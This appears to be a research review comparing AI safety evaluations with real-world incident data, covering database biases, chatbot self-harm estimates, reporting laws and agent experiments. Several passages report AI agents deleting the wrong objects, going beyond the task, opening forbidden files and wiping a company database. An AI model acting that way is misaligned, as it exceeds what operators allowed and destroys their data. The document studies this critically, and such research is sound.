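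The test has several weak points. Abraham and colleagues say it covers 85 months, but the period they give, January 2019 to February 2025, is 74 months. The two series also don't cover the same events. The database series appears to include Tesla cars with driver assistance, which need a human supervisor, and crashes outside California, such as the 2018 one in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. It also includes an incident involving Waze, a navigation app, during a wildfire. Some of these cases predate the comparison, but the researchers acknowledge that the incidents they counted come from several jurisdictions. A fairer test would use only driverless cars in California.

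The phase comparison is also harsh because it puts months without a recorded incident in a separate phase. The database had 46 such months and the DMV series had none, so the two could agree in at most 39 months. They agreed in 13. The database's monthly counts also never exceed 4, so they contain a lot of random variation, and even an unbiased sample of that size would follow the DMV figures only loosely.

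The test shows that monthly changes in the database are a poor guide to how many self-driving cars are crashing. It doesn't show whether the database has the right proportions of different kinds of harm, which matters more for comparing clear and unclear rules. A database could misrepresent when fraud and chatbot harm occur and still correctly show that fraud is more common.

Individual entries are more useful than the counts. Abraham and colleagues read the reports and identified turning points: Waymo's first recorded Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and its withdrawal after the 2023 accident. They argue that a panel of experts could do the same for other technologies, though their attempt is weak evidence because they had already analysed the DMV data. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a study of what deepfake detectors are designed to catch, also uses the database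 to verify particular incidents and does not infer from it how common such incidents are.

### Twelve records and four million conversations

No authority collects mandatory reports about what chatbots tell suicidal people, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate how many U.S. users' conversations about suicide or self-harm included a response that encouraged or failed to discourage it. They compared 2024 with 2025 and also searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries.

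| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a poor response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a poor response (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Anyone who looked only at the database would conclude that the problem had become six times worse. On these estimates, the total grew by two thirds and the rate fell by almost half. The formula accounts for the difference:

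6 = 3 × 0.56 × 3.6

Exposure tripled, the rate of poor responses fell to 56% of its earlier level, and the chance that a poor response led to a database entry rose 3.6-fold.

Part of that last increase comes from what counts as an entry. Of the 12 matches in 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests, and three were composites covering many people or chatbots. Entries for individual cases rose from 2 to 6, and the chance of such a case being recorded rose by a factor of 1.8. With so few entries, one more in 2024 would change these increases a lot.

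The estimate in the millions rests on a chain of assumptions:

- OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply this figure to every chatbot and to both years.
- They estimate the number of American chatbot users from ChatGPT's worldwide users, the share of them who live in the United States (18%), and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services. They fill in missing months by drawing straight lines.
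- They count one relevant conversation per affected user per week.
- They assume that 60% of these conversations got a poor response until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They derived these figures from OpenAI's tests of successive models, and they assume that other companies' chatbots performed equally well and improved at the same time.

The last assumption matters most because OpenAI had run those tests on what it called challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that fails in 60% of challenging conversations may fail in a far smaller share of ordinary ones, so 4 million could be much too high. The direction of the trend could still be right if the models also improved on ordinary conversations.

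Generalising from OpenAI to other chatbot companies is also risky. Character.AI, for example, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers, and offers characters that tend to agree with the user. If every chatbot except ChatGPT had kept failing 60% of the time, the overall rate for 2025 would have been about 43% instead of 33%, with roughly 5 million poor responses. The rate would still have fallen, but the evidence for that fall would come entirely from OpenAI's figures about its own products.

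Mengesha and colleagues guess that their harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. In a simulation with errors of that size, the conclusion that exposure rose and harm per exposure fell gets a weight of 59%, the conclusion that both rose gets 10%, and no clear answer gets 32%. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a percentage, so an error in the number of conversations would change both figures and leave harm per exposure unchanged. The simulation overstates the uncertainty in that respect, but it can't account for the possibility that OpenAI's tests are a poor guide to real conversations.

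The steady increase in the annual totals also obscures a reversal in the weekly number of poor responses, which, if the assumptions hold, grew until the summer of 2025 and then fell rapidly. In January 2024 there were about 34 million weekly users, and applying 0.15% and then 60% gives about 31,000 poor responses a week. The weekly figure later passed 100,000, but by December 2025 it was down to about 29,000, because only 8% of responses were poor even though there were 243 million users.

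Mengesha and colleagues examined five questions about AI incidents and concluded that public data couldn't answer three of them, which concerned cyberattacks on large financial firms, deepfake investment scams, and wrongful arrests after a false facial-recognition match. The attacks and scams are deliberate, and nobody knows how many attempts fail, so there is no total number of attempts from which to calculate a rate. For the arrests, nobody systematically counts how often state and local police run facial-recognition searches.

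Data from AI companies only partly fill such gaps. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that these data cover only active users, and compare relying on them to studying smoking only in people who buy cigarettes. Testing whether unclear situations cause more harm per exposure than clear ones requires exposure figures for both, and none exist for fraud, the largest group of clear cases.

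### Which way does the bias run?

The argument that databases understate harm in unclear situations is strongest for companion chatbots. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that incident records are more likely to include events that are sudden, alarming and visible to the law. A person who gradually becomes more isolated may never blame the chatbot. The study also has no first-hand accounts from children, because every case reached the researchers through a journalist, a court, a regulator or a company.

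AI companies' own data suggest that incident databases could be missing many cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for this. But the disclosure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these people, many of whom would have been ill anyway. It counts people at risk, so it can't be used as a count of missing incidents.

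Harm from vague instructions to AI agents probably goes unreported for a different reason. A company knows when its agent has deleted its data, but may not want its customers to find out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, notes that its counts depend on who publishes reports, and that one independent research site supplied more cases than any other source. People also seldom report a safeguard that worked, such as an agent that stopped to ask before deleting anything. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

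Novel or scandalous incidents, by contrast, are more likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues judge that a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States is among the events most likely to reach a database. In aviation, research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) shows that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer. Similarly, a teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot is more newsworthy than yet another voice-cloning scam. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public attention inflates the count in the AI Incident Database, while incidents that have become routine lose coverage. Its guess is that underreporting is by far the larger effect.

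Routine crimes are a large part of the clear cases, and databases miss most of them. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries for deepfake investment scams in the AI Incident Database for that year, some covering many victims. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer organisation. At that rate, the FBI complaints would imply more than 90,000 victims. According to *The Deepfakes We Missed*, counts of AI-generated child abuse images are also too low, because investigators mostly find material on the open web and miss what people share through encrypted channels.

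Some cases are unusually well recorded even though the rules are contested. An artist or publisher who thinks an AI company has stolen their work can sue, and the lawsuit is public. The bias therefore depends less on whether the rule was clear than on whether the harm was sudden, visible and worth suing over. Emotional dependence is also contested, but it is gradual, hard to see and rarely worth suing over, so databases are likely to miss more of it.

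It is uncertain whether databases favour clear or unclear cases overall, and even a small difference in how often each is recorded would matter. A rough sorting of the incidents involving children gave 724 clear cases and at most 406 unclear ones. If databases are 1.8 times as likely to record a clear case as an unclear one, the true numbers are about equal. In the self-harm example, the chance of being recorded changed by at least that factor within a single year, for a single kind of harm. The recorded majority of clear cases is therefore weak evidence about the real proportions, though it does prove that many clear cases exist.

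### How reliable are the labels?

Even a complete database would be of little use if people couldn't agree on how to classify its incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's June 2026 pilot study also tested how well language models can classify them. The two experts resolved their disagreements to produce final labels for the ten incidents, and eight models labelled the same incidents.

Before that discussion, the experts had agreed more on how the EU's AI Act would rank the risk (0.56) than on severity (0.31). Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU ranking. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus matched or beat the experts' agreement on all five sets of labels.

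This result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which they measured the improvement, though they plan to use fresh incidents for later checks. For labels that apply once per incident, a single changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because it sets their agreement with the experts' final labels against the agreement between two experts. The final labels are easier to match because discussion removes some individual mistakes. The experts also hardly agree with each other on severity, so matching them on it means little.

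In other tests, models were also about as consistent as people. When Popchanovska and colleagues had two people and a model label responses to incidents, kappa was 0.76 between the people and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. But an average can hide an unreliable label. For the category covering protections against conflicts of interest, kappa between the people was only 0.17.

Severity labels can also measure something other than harm. Abraham and colleagues tried weighting self-driving incidents by a database field that rates overall impact on a four-step scale. None of the 75 incidents had the top rating, "severe", although the series included fatal crashes. Only three had the second-highest rating, and two of these were the Waze incident and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. The raters had been judging implications for national security, so using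 this field as a severity weight would give the Tesla allegations more weight than some fatal crashes.

Harm to people may be harder to label than technical faults. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used votes from three language models to categorize 6,639 incidents. Security advisories, which engineers write in precise terms, supplied 6,297 of them, and AIAAIC's news summaries supplied the other 342. The study notes that its counts for the AIAAIC incidents rest on weaker measurement. None of these tests included labels for whether the rule was clear, contested or underspecified, so nobody knows how well people or models would agree on the distinction that matters most here.

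### What companies have to report

Laws that require reporting could remove some of these biases, as they did for self-driving cars. The laws that apply to AI in general are much narrower. The table shows the EU and New York rules as Mengesha et al. and Gomez et al. described them in spring 2026, and the California law as it stood in November.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
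| EU AI Act | Companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", nearly always after harm has occurred |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California |

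None of these laws would create a public database. The two state laws don't require publication, and EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. A separate 2023 rule in China requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

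California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The deletion of PocketOS's database, a fake nude image and a lonely man's dependence on a chatbot all fall far below these thresholds. The state's AI safety law also leaves out some more dramatic events. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blames the decision to settle for a narrower bill.

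Developers' reporting duties in California currently come from SB 53, but the law may soon change. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order asked for recommendations by 16 November on wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 November the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

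Gomez and colleagues tested rules of this kind by writing eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention and applying them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden events with an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack in which the attackers used Claude. They were much harder to apply to psychological harm from chatbots, because no single conversation was serious enough to qualify. The harm qualified only after the researchers pooled many cases. Even then, it scored in the middle of several categories on their written scale without reaching "severe" in any of them, and the scale had no way to add those scores up.

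They conclude that lawmakers tend to require incident reports for harms that already have agreed definitions, which leaves out manipulation and psychological harm. Critics see the same tendency in safety evaluations. If both are right, mandatory reports will have some of the same gaps as the tests, and comparing the two could make the tests look better than they are.

Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring continuous harm the way banks monitor fraud. Banks always lose some money to fraud, and they raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. A chatbot company could track how many users show signs of crisis and report an unusual rise. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures for overlapping but different problems.

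Companies also have a reason to avoid keeping such records. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that an honest account of a failure is exactly what a victim's lawyers would want to see. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Aviation has dealt with this problem partly by separating learning from punishment. Wei and Heim describe at least eight voluntary reporting programmes that the US aviation regulator runs for different groups of workers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife get reported. But a bird strike is much easier to recognise than an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, so AI companies would probably report a much smaller share of the harms that databases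 miss most.

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they have collected such data for decades and companies object less. That may be the only politically realistic way to begin. But most security incidents, such as break-ins and stolen data, violate clear rules, so the records would improve first for the kind of harm they already cover best.

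## What do direct comparisons of evaluations and incidents show?

The simplest way to look for a mismatch is to sort evaluations and incidents into the same categories and compare the proportions. A few researchers have done something close to this and found large gaps. But they sorted by topic, such as bias or fraud, or by the setting where harm arises. No published study seems to have sorted both evaluations and incidents by how clear the rules were.

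### What developers warn about

Developers who share AI models on the website Hugging Face often attach a model card, a page describing what the model does and how it might fail. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers mentioned across 461,181 of these cards, collected in July 2024, with two other sources. These are the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 frameworks by researchers and industry, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. All three sources use the seven topics below. The last column divides the developers' share by the incidents' share, so a number below 1 means that a topic makes up a smaller share of the risks developers mention than of the incidents.

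| Topic | Developers | Researchers | Incidents | Developers ÷ incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40% with the next row | 27% | 1.6 |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 37% | See above | 24% | 1.5 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | 0.8 |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% | 0.2 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | 0.4 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% | Under 0.5 |
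| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% | 0.3 |

The biggest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents, yet all malicious use makes up only 4% of what developers mention. Unclear rules can't easily explain this, because almost everyone agrees that fraud is wrong. Rao and colleagues suggest instead that malicious use depends on unpredictable human behaviour, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers.

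Overreliance on AI is much more contested, but that doesn't seem to keep researchers, at least, from discussing it. They mention it more than its share of recorded incidents would suggest, which may be justified because incident databases probably miss a lot of slow psychological harm.

The comparison is seriously limited because model cards contain warnings, and a developer can warn that a model may be biased without testing it. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85% had nothing substantive in it, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. Many of the others contained text copied from another card, and Rao and colleagues counted every copy, so one warning could count many times. Some warnings, such as "makes mistakes", are also too vague to test.

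### Running safeguards on real failures

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, came closer to testing this. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 harmful chatbot conversations for which all or much of the wording was public. In one, someone asked Microsoft's Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and it replied that "it was made up". In another, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist.

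The researchers made a harmless version of each conversation by correcting the chatbot's replies. They then ran both versions through three general-purpose language models and ten moderation systems, which screen messages for unsafe content. A good system should flag the original conversations but not the corrected ones. The results for seven of the thirteen show how widely performance varied.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged, out of 68 | Harmless conversations flagged, out of 68 |
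|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The published false-alarm rates are misleading because the researchers divided false alarms by all the conversations a system flagged instead of by the 68 harmless ones. LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68 harmless conversations, which is 51%, but its published rate is 40%.

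The two general-purpose models in the table did much better than the moderation systems. They received whole conversations, whereas most of the moderation systems judged single messages or only the latest exchange. They also had a list of ten hazards to look for, including bad guidance to vulnerable people and damage to a company's brand. But the researchers wrote that list after studying these incidents, so nobody could have given the models the same guidance beforehand. GPT-4o had also drafted the harmless versions, and the models may have recognised famous failures such as Tay's.

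More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation. The rule against making up facts is clear, but it can be hard to check. For example, a filter without reliable sources can't verify a claim that a politician is a terrorist.

The sample also leaves out most people harmed by AI. Le Jeune and colleagues included only text chatbots and counted only harm to the companies running them, which was damage to the company's reputation in almost 90% of cases. A pensioner who lost their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice wouldn't appear. These limits help explain why intentional abuse caused only 15% of their incidents, a far lower share than in the broader databases.

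Kong used a similar method for schoolwork. A language model read descriptions of 13 incidents and wrote five harmful requests for each, and Kong added 65 safe ones. Three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, each caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests. Two versions let through a request for a way to cheat on a maths test.

More than half of the harmful requests concerned cheating at school, but Llama Guard's standard categories cover dangers such as violence and weapons, not academic dishonesty. The low scores may therefore reflect what its developers chose to block more than how well it works. All three versions also let through a request for answers to science questions before an exam, which could come from someone cheating or someone revising. Kong acknowledges that vague definitions of unsafe content are a key problem, and an unclear rule may have contributed to the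 gap in this case.

### The claim about human interaction

In the research proposal *Beyond Templates* (2025), De Miguel Velázquez says that 69% of real-world AI harms occur when people interact with AI, but that less than 10% of safety evaluations in 2024 covered such harms. The 69% comes from a 2024 article, *Decoding Real-World AI Incidents*, in which De Miguel Velázquez and three colleagues classified incidents from the AI Incident Database. The other figure comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), in which Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues surveyed evaluations they knew of by 10 October 2023. Their survey therefore can't show what evaluators did in 2024.

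*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) is a later version of the survey. It used a more systematic search, reviewed over 200 evaluations published up to 15 December 2023, and also found that most examined a model's output in isolation. Developers have since added long conversations to their tests, though mostly with simulated users.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar number, with about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 involving human data. This figure covers AI research in general, so it doesn't confirm the one about safety evaluations.

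A deeper problem with comparing 69% and 10% is that the three layers of evaluation Weidinger and colleagues distinguish can all address the same harm. Capability evaluations examine what a model produces, human-interaction evaluations study people using it, and systemic evaluations look at its effects on society. To study dangerous chemistry, for example, an evaluator could check whether a model gives hazardous instructions or watch whether people using it as a laboratory assistant follow such instructions by mistake.

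Both tests concern the same accident, but only the study with people would count towards the 10%. "Human interaction" describes where harm arises when it is applied to incidents, but how the test is done when it is applied to evaluations. Comparing the two percentages therefore exaggerates the gap, and nobody has measured by how much.

Tests without people can mislead. De Miguel Velázquez cites research in which language models scored almost perfectly on a medical benchmark but were less accurate when people used them. This supports testing with people, but it isn't evidence about unclear rules, because doctors and patients agree that medical answers should be accurate.

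Weidinger and colleagues also found that 75% of evaluations targeted text, while only four evaluations covered audio and none covered video. They thought this might be partly because text generators became popular first, and said it did not come from a principled assessment of where harm was likely. Many later incidents involved deepfake video, which supports the complaint that evaluations miss areas where harm occurs. But the focus on text suggests that evaluators followed the order in which the technologies became popular, rather than choosing areas with clear rules.

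### Why topics can't settle the question

Most topics include both clear and contested cases. Rao and colleagues mention a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, which everybody would call a failure. They also mention a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman was a Barbie doll, after 11 rows of men. The doll was plainly a poor result, but people disagree about whether the results should match the actual share of chief executives who are women or show a more equal mix.

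Classifying discrimination as clear rather than contested can reverse the conclusion. If discrimination, overreliance and social harm are contested and everything else is clear, contested topics make up about 46% of the risks that developers mention and 33% of incidents, so developers would be giving them extra attention. If discrimination counts as clear instead, contested topics make up about 2% of the risks mentioned and 6% of incidents, so developers would be neglecting them. Both classifications are too crude, because discrimination includes clear cases, such as racial slurs, and contested ones, such as disputed image searches.

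*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* by De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) seems to come closest to measuring disagreement about what a system should do. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers what they wanted from AI in particular tasks, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative when drafting a legal case. A language model then read news about workplace incidents and judged whether the system had shown a trait that workers didn't want, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait.

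By this measure, unwanted traits contributed to 179 of 214 incidents, or 84%. The researchers attribute about three quarters of the affected tasks to developers, because the developers in the survey had preferred the trait that workers didn't want. But a developer can want an imaginative assistant without wanting it to invent court cases, as a legal tool in South Africa reportedly did, so this preference doesn't show that the rules were contested. The developers in the survey also hadn't necessarily built the systems, and the study didn't include any evaluations.

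De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues did, however, ask workers about tasks in general rather than about the incidents, which is worth copying because the workers' answers didn't depend on knowing what had gone wrong.

### How to test the claim directly

A direct test would compare a sample of evaluation items with a sample of incidents. Both samples should cover the same kinds of system over the same period, such as chatbots and AI agents in 2026. Otherwise, the incidents could be mostly fake videos and the evaluations mostly text prompts, and the comparison would largely measure that difference. Researchers should choose evaluations first and then items within each one, so that a benchmark with 100,000 questions doesn't dominate the sample. They should also include red-teaming and studies of users, and give more weight to tests that developers actually run.

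The researchers would rewrite every item and incident as a short description in the same format. It would say what the system was, what somebody asked it to do, what it knew and what rules its operator had given it. It would leave out the answer key, the outcome and whether the case came from a test or from real life. Two coders would then answer three questions about each description, without seeing each other's answers:

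1. Would informed people disagree about what the system should do? If so, the rule is contested.
2. Does the request leave unstated whether, on what or how far the system should act? If so, the instruction is underspecified.
3. If the answer to both is no, does anyone effectively prevent the conduct? If not, the rule is clear but unenforced.

A case would count as unclear if either of the first two answers was yes. Cases with clear but unenforced rules would count as clear, but the researchers would report them separately because they need a different remedy. Coders should answer the third question last, using a separate file, because details about enforcement could reveal which cases were real.

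Two coders from similar backgrounds might agree on a question that other people disagree about, so for the first question it would be better to ask a varied panel what the system should do and see how much the answers differ. The researchers should decide in advance how much disagreement makes a rule contested.

Coders should also label each case without first seeing a suggested answer. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues had two people say whether they agreed with a language model's choice of tasks and traits. The two agreed closely with each other, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87, but seeing the same suggested answers may have raised their agreement. A larger panel could carefully label a subset of cases to estimate how often the ordinary coders were wrong.

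Severity is harder to handle because raters often disagree about it. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking harms by severity instead of giving them exact scores. Ranks avoid false precision, but they can't be meaningfully added up to give total harm. A practical compromise is to try several sets of severity weights and see whether the conclusion changes.

Finally, the researchers would divide each group's share of evaluations by its share of harm:

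ratio = share of evaluations / share of harm

A ratio of 1 would mean that a group's shares of testing and harm are equal, and a ratio below 1 would mean that its share of testing is smaller.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers classify 80% of evaluation items as clear and 20% as unclear. They also collect 100 incidents, 60 clear and 40 unclear. Three of the clear incidents and 17 of the unclear ones are grave, and the researchers count each grave incident as five slight ones.

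The clear incidents then contribute 57 + (3 × 5) = 72 units of harm, or 40% of the total, and the unclear ones contribute 23 + (17 × 5) = 108, or 60%. Dividing the share of testing by the share of harm gives 80/40 = 2.0 for clear situations and 20/60 = 0.33 for unclear ones, so clear situations get six times as much testing relative to their harm. Other severity weights change the size of this gap, but clear situations still get more testing relative to their harm.

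| Weight of a grave incident | Unclear share of harm | Ratio for clear situations | Ratio for unclear situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 48% | 1.52 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.57 | 0.29 |

Coders will make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 80% of unclear cases and wrongly call 10% of clear cases unclear, with the same error rates for grave and slight harm. The unclear share of harm would then appear to be

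(0.8 × 60%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 52%

The same mistakes would raise the unclear share of evaluations from 20% to 24%. The ratio for unclear situations would appear to be 24/52 = 0.46 instead of 0.33, making the mismatch look smaller than it is. If the researchers know the error rates, they can recover the true share:

true share = (observed share − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

For harm, this gives (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.60, as it should.

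A third sample, of ordinary use, would help to show whether evaluators avoid unclear situations or only test them less than the harm might justify. Suppose that only 15% of ordinary requests are unclear. Unclear requests would then make up 15% of use but cause 60% of the harm, so each would be about 8.5 times as harmful on average as a clear request. But evaluators, with 20% of their items on unclear situations, would be testing them slightly more than their share of ordinary use. They would not be avoiding unclear situations, even though 20% is well below the 60% of harm that those situations cause.

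### The danger of hindsight

A rule often looks clear only after somebody gets hurt, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. For example, coding agents destroyed a live system's passwords while tidying a folder. A reviewer who knows about the passwords may think the agents obviously should have asked first, while one who sees only the request and the list of files may think that deleting old files is part of tidying.

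It could ruin the comparison because incidents have known victims and most test items don't. In the invented example, suppose that coders who know the outcomes recognise only 30% of the unclear incidents, and that they still wrongly call 10% of the clear ones unclear. The unclear share of harm would appear to be

(0.3 × 60%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 22%

If the evaluations are coded no less accurately than before, their unclear share still appears to be 24%. The ratio becomes 24/22 = 1.09, and the mismatch disappears. Correcting both shares with the old error rates would increase the error, because those rates no longer apply to the incidents.

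The existing studies are exposed to this bias. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues had a language model use news written after the event to judge whether an incident would still have happened if the AI had behaved differently. Le Jeune and colleagues gave their models a list of hazards drawn from the same incidents. Kong told a language model to write requests with harmful intent, so it portrayed pupils as clearly intending to cheat when their real motives might have been mixed or innocent.

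Hiding the outcome from coders helps, but the case description can still reveal it. A news report may mention a company's backups only because an AI agent deleted them, and a coder who reads about backups will guess what happened. Where logs exist, researchers should reconstruct the situation from those instead. They could also mix in similar cases that ended well and use only rules written before the incident, though coders will still recognise famous cases.

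Researchers could also measure hindsight bias by showing the outcome to a random half of the coders. If 55% of the coders who didn't know the outcome called a case unclear, and only 30% of those who knew it did, hindsight would account for the difference.

Clear cases seemed to outnumber unclear ones among the child-safety incidents, but the people who coded them had read news reports of the harm, so hindsight may have made some cases look clearer than they were. Hindsight is unlikely to have affected the coding of cases involving sexual images or exploitation of children, which almost anyone would condemn in advance. It could more easily have affected the coding of other breaches of regulations and governance rules, some of which may have looked like breaches only after a child had come to harm.

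## Do unclear instructions make AI systems do more harm?

An incident record can show that harm followed a vague instruction, but not that a clearer one would have prevented it. People in a hurry, for example, might both give vague instructions and skip backups. Experiments can isolate the effect of the wording by giving an AI system the same task with clear and unclear instructions. They also reduce hindsight bias, because researchers can decide what counts as a mistake before the experiment starts.

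Three studies from 2026 ran similar tests on AI agents. Unclear requests led to more violations in all three, but the most dramatic figure is misleading.

### The same task in clear and vague words

Ji and colleagues wrote 69 routine tasks in running servers and releasing software. They based each one on a real incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. One task is to delete a stale branch, an old line of work left in a project's code. The clearest wordings of a task name the exact target, while the vaguest use phrases such as "the old one" when several things fit that description.

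Each task came in 32 wordings. The researchers varied how clearly the request stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system (two levels). One wording of each task was fully explicit and served as a control. The files, tools and correct outcome stayed the same across all versions of a task.

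The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4 and Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They ran each model in one or two of three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), which made five combinations. The agents could run commands without asking for permission. A program then compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had done exactly what was intended, changed the wrong object, gone further than the task required, or made both mistakes.

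| | Target named | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted, share of all runs | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Did only the right thing, share of runs with an action | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed the wrong object, share of runs with an action | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Went further than necessary, share of runs with an action | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives the chance that a request ends with a change to the wrong object:

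named target: 70.9% × 9.6% = 6.8%

vaguest target: 59.5% × 75.1% = 44.7%

The vaguest requests therefore led to this mistake about 6.6 times as often. Vagueness about the action mattered less. The share of entirely correct actions fell from 50.9% at the lowest level of vagueness to 29.4% at the highest.

Ji and colleagues say in their summary that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages leave out runs in which the agent did nothing. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Even when requests named the target, agents still went too far in almost a third of the runs in which they acted. Some of those requests were vague about the action, which may partly explain this.

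*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of work with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested five models with each of four harnesses, the software that passes instructions to a model and carries out its commands. Each of the 48 tasks had a fully specified version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. Running every version three times with all 20 combinations of model and harness gave 20,160 runs. Programs checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the restrictions in the fully specified version.

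In one task, the agent has to find three possible times for a customer meeting across time zones and draft the invitation. In the full version, the agent may not open protected profiles or validation files.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% |
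| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The fall from 98.7% to 4.7% is weaker evidence that missing information causes harm than it appears. In the scheduling task, Huang and colleagues removed the ban on opening the files and the descriptions that marked them as private. They also told the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seemed useful, then marked it down for doing so. A conscientious human assistant with the same instructions would probably have failed too.

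The versions with an unclear goal or context provide better evidence, because the researchers tried to leave the restrictions unchanged. Agents broke the restrictions in 1.3% of fully specified runs and in 5.7% to 8.3% of runs where the goal or context was unclear. But the usual result of an unclear goal or context was unfinished work, which is seldom dangerous.

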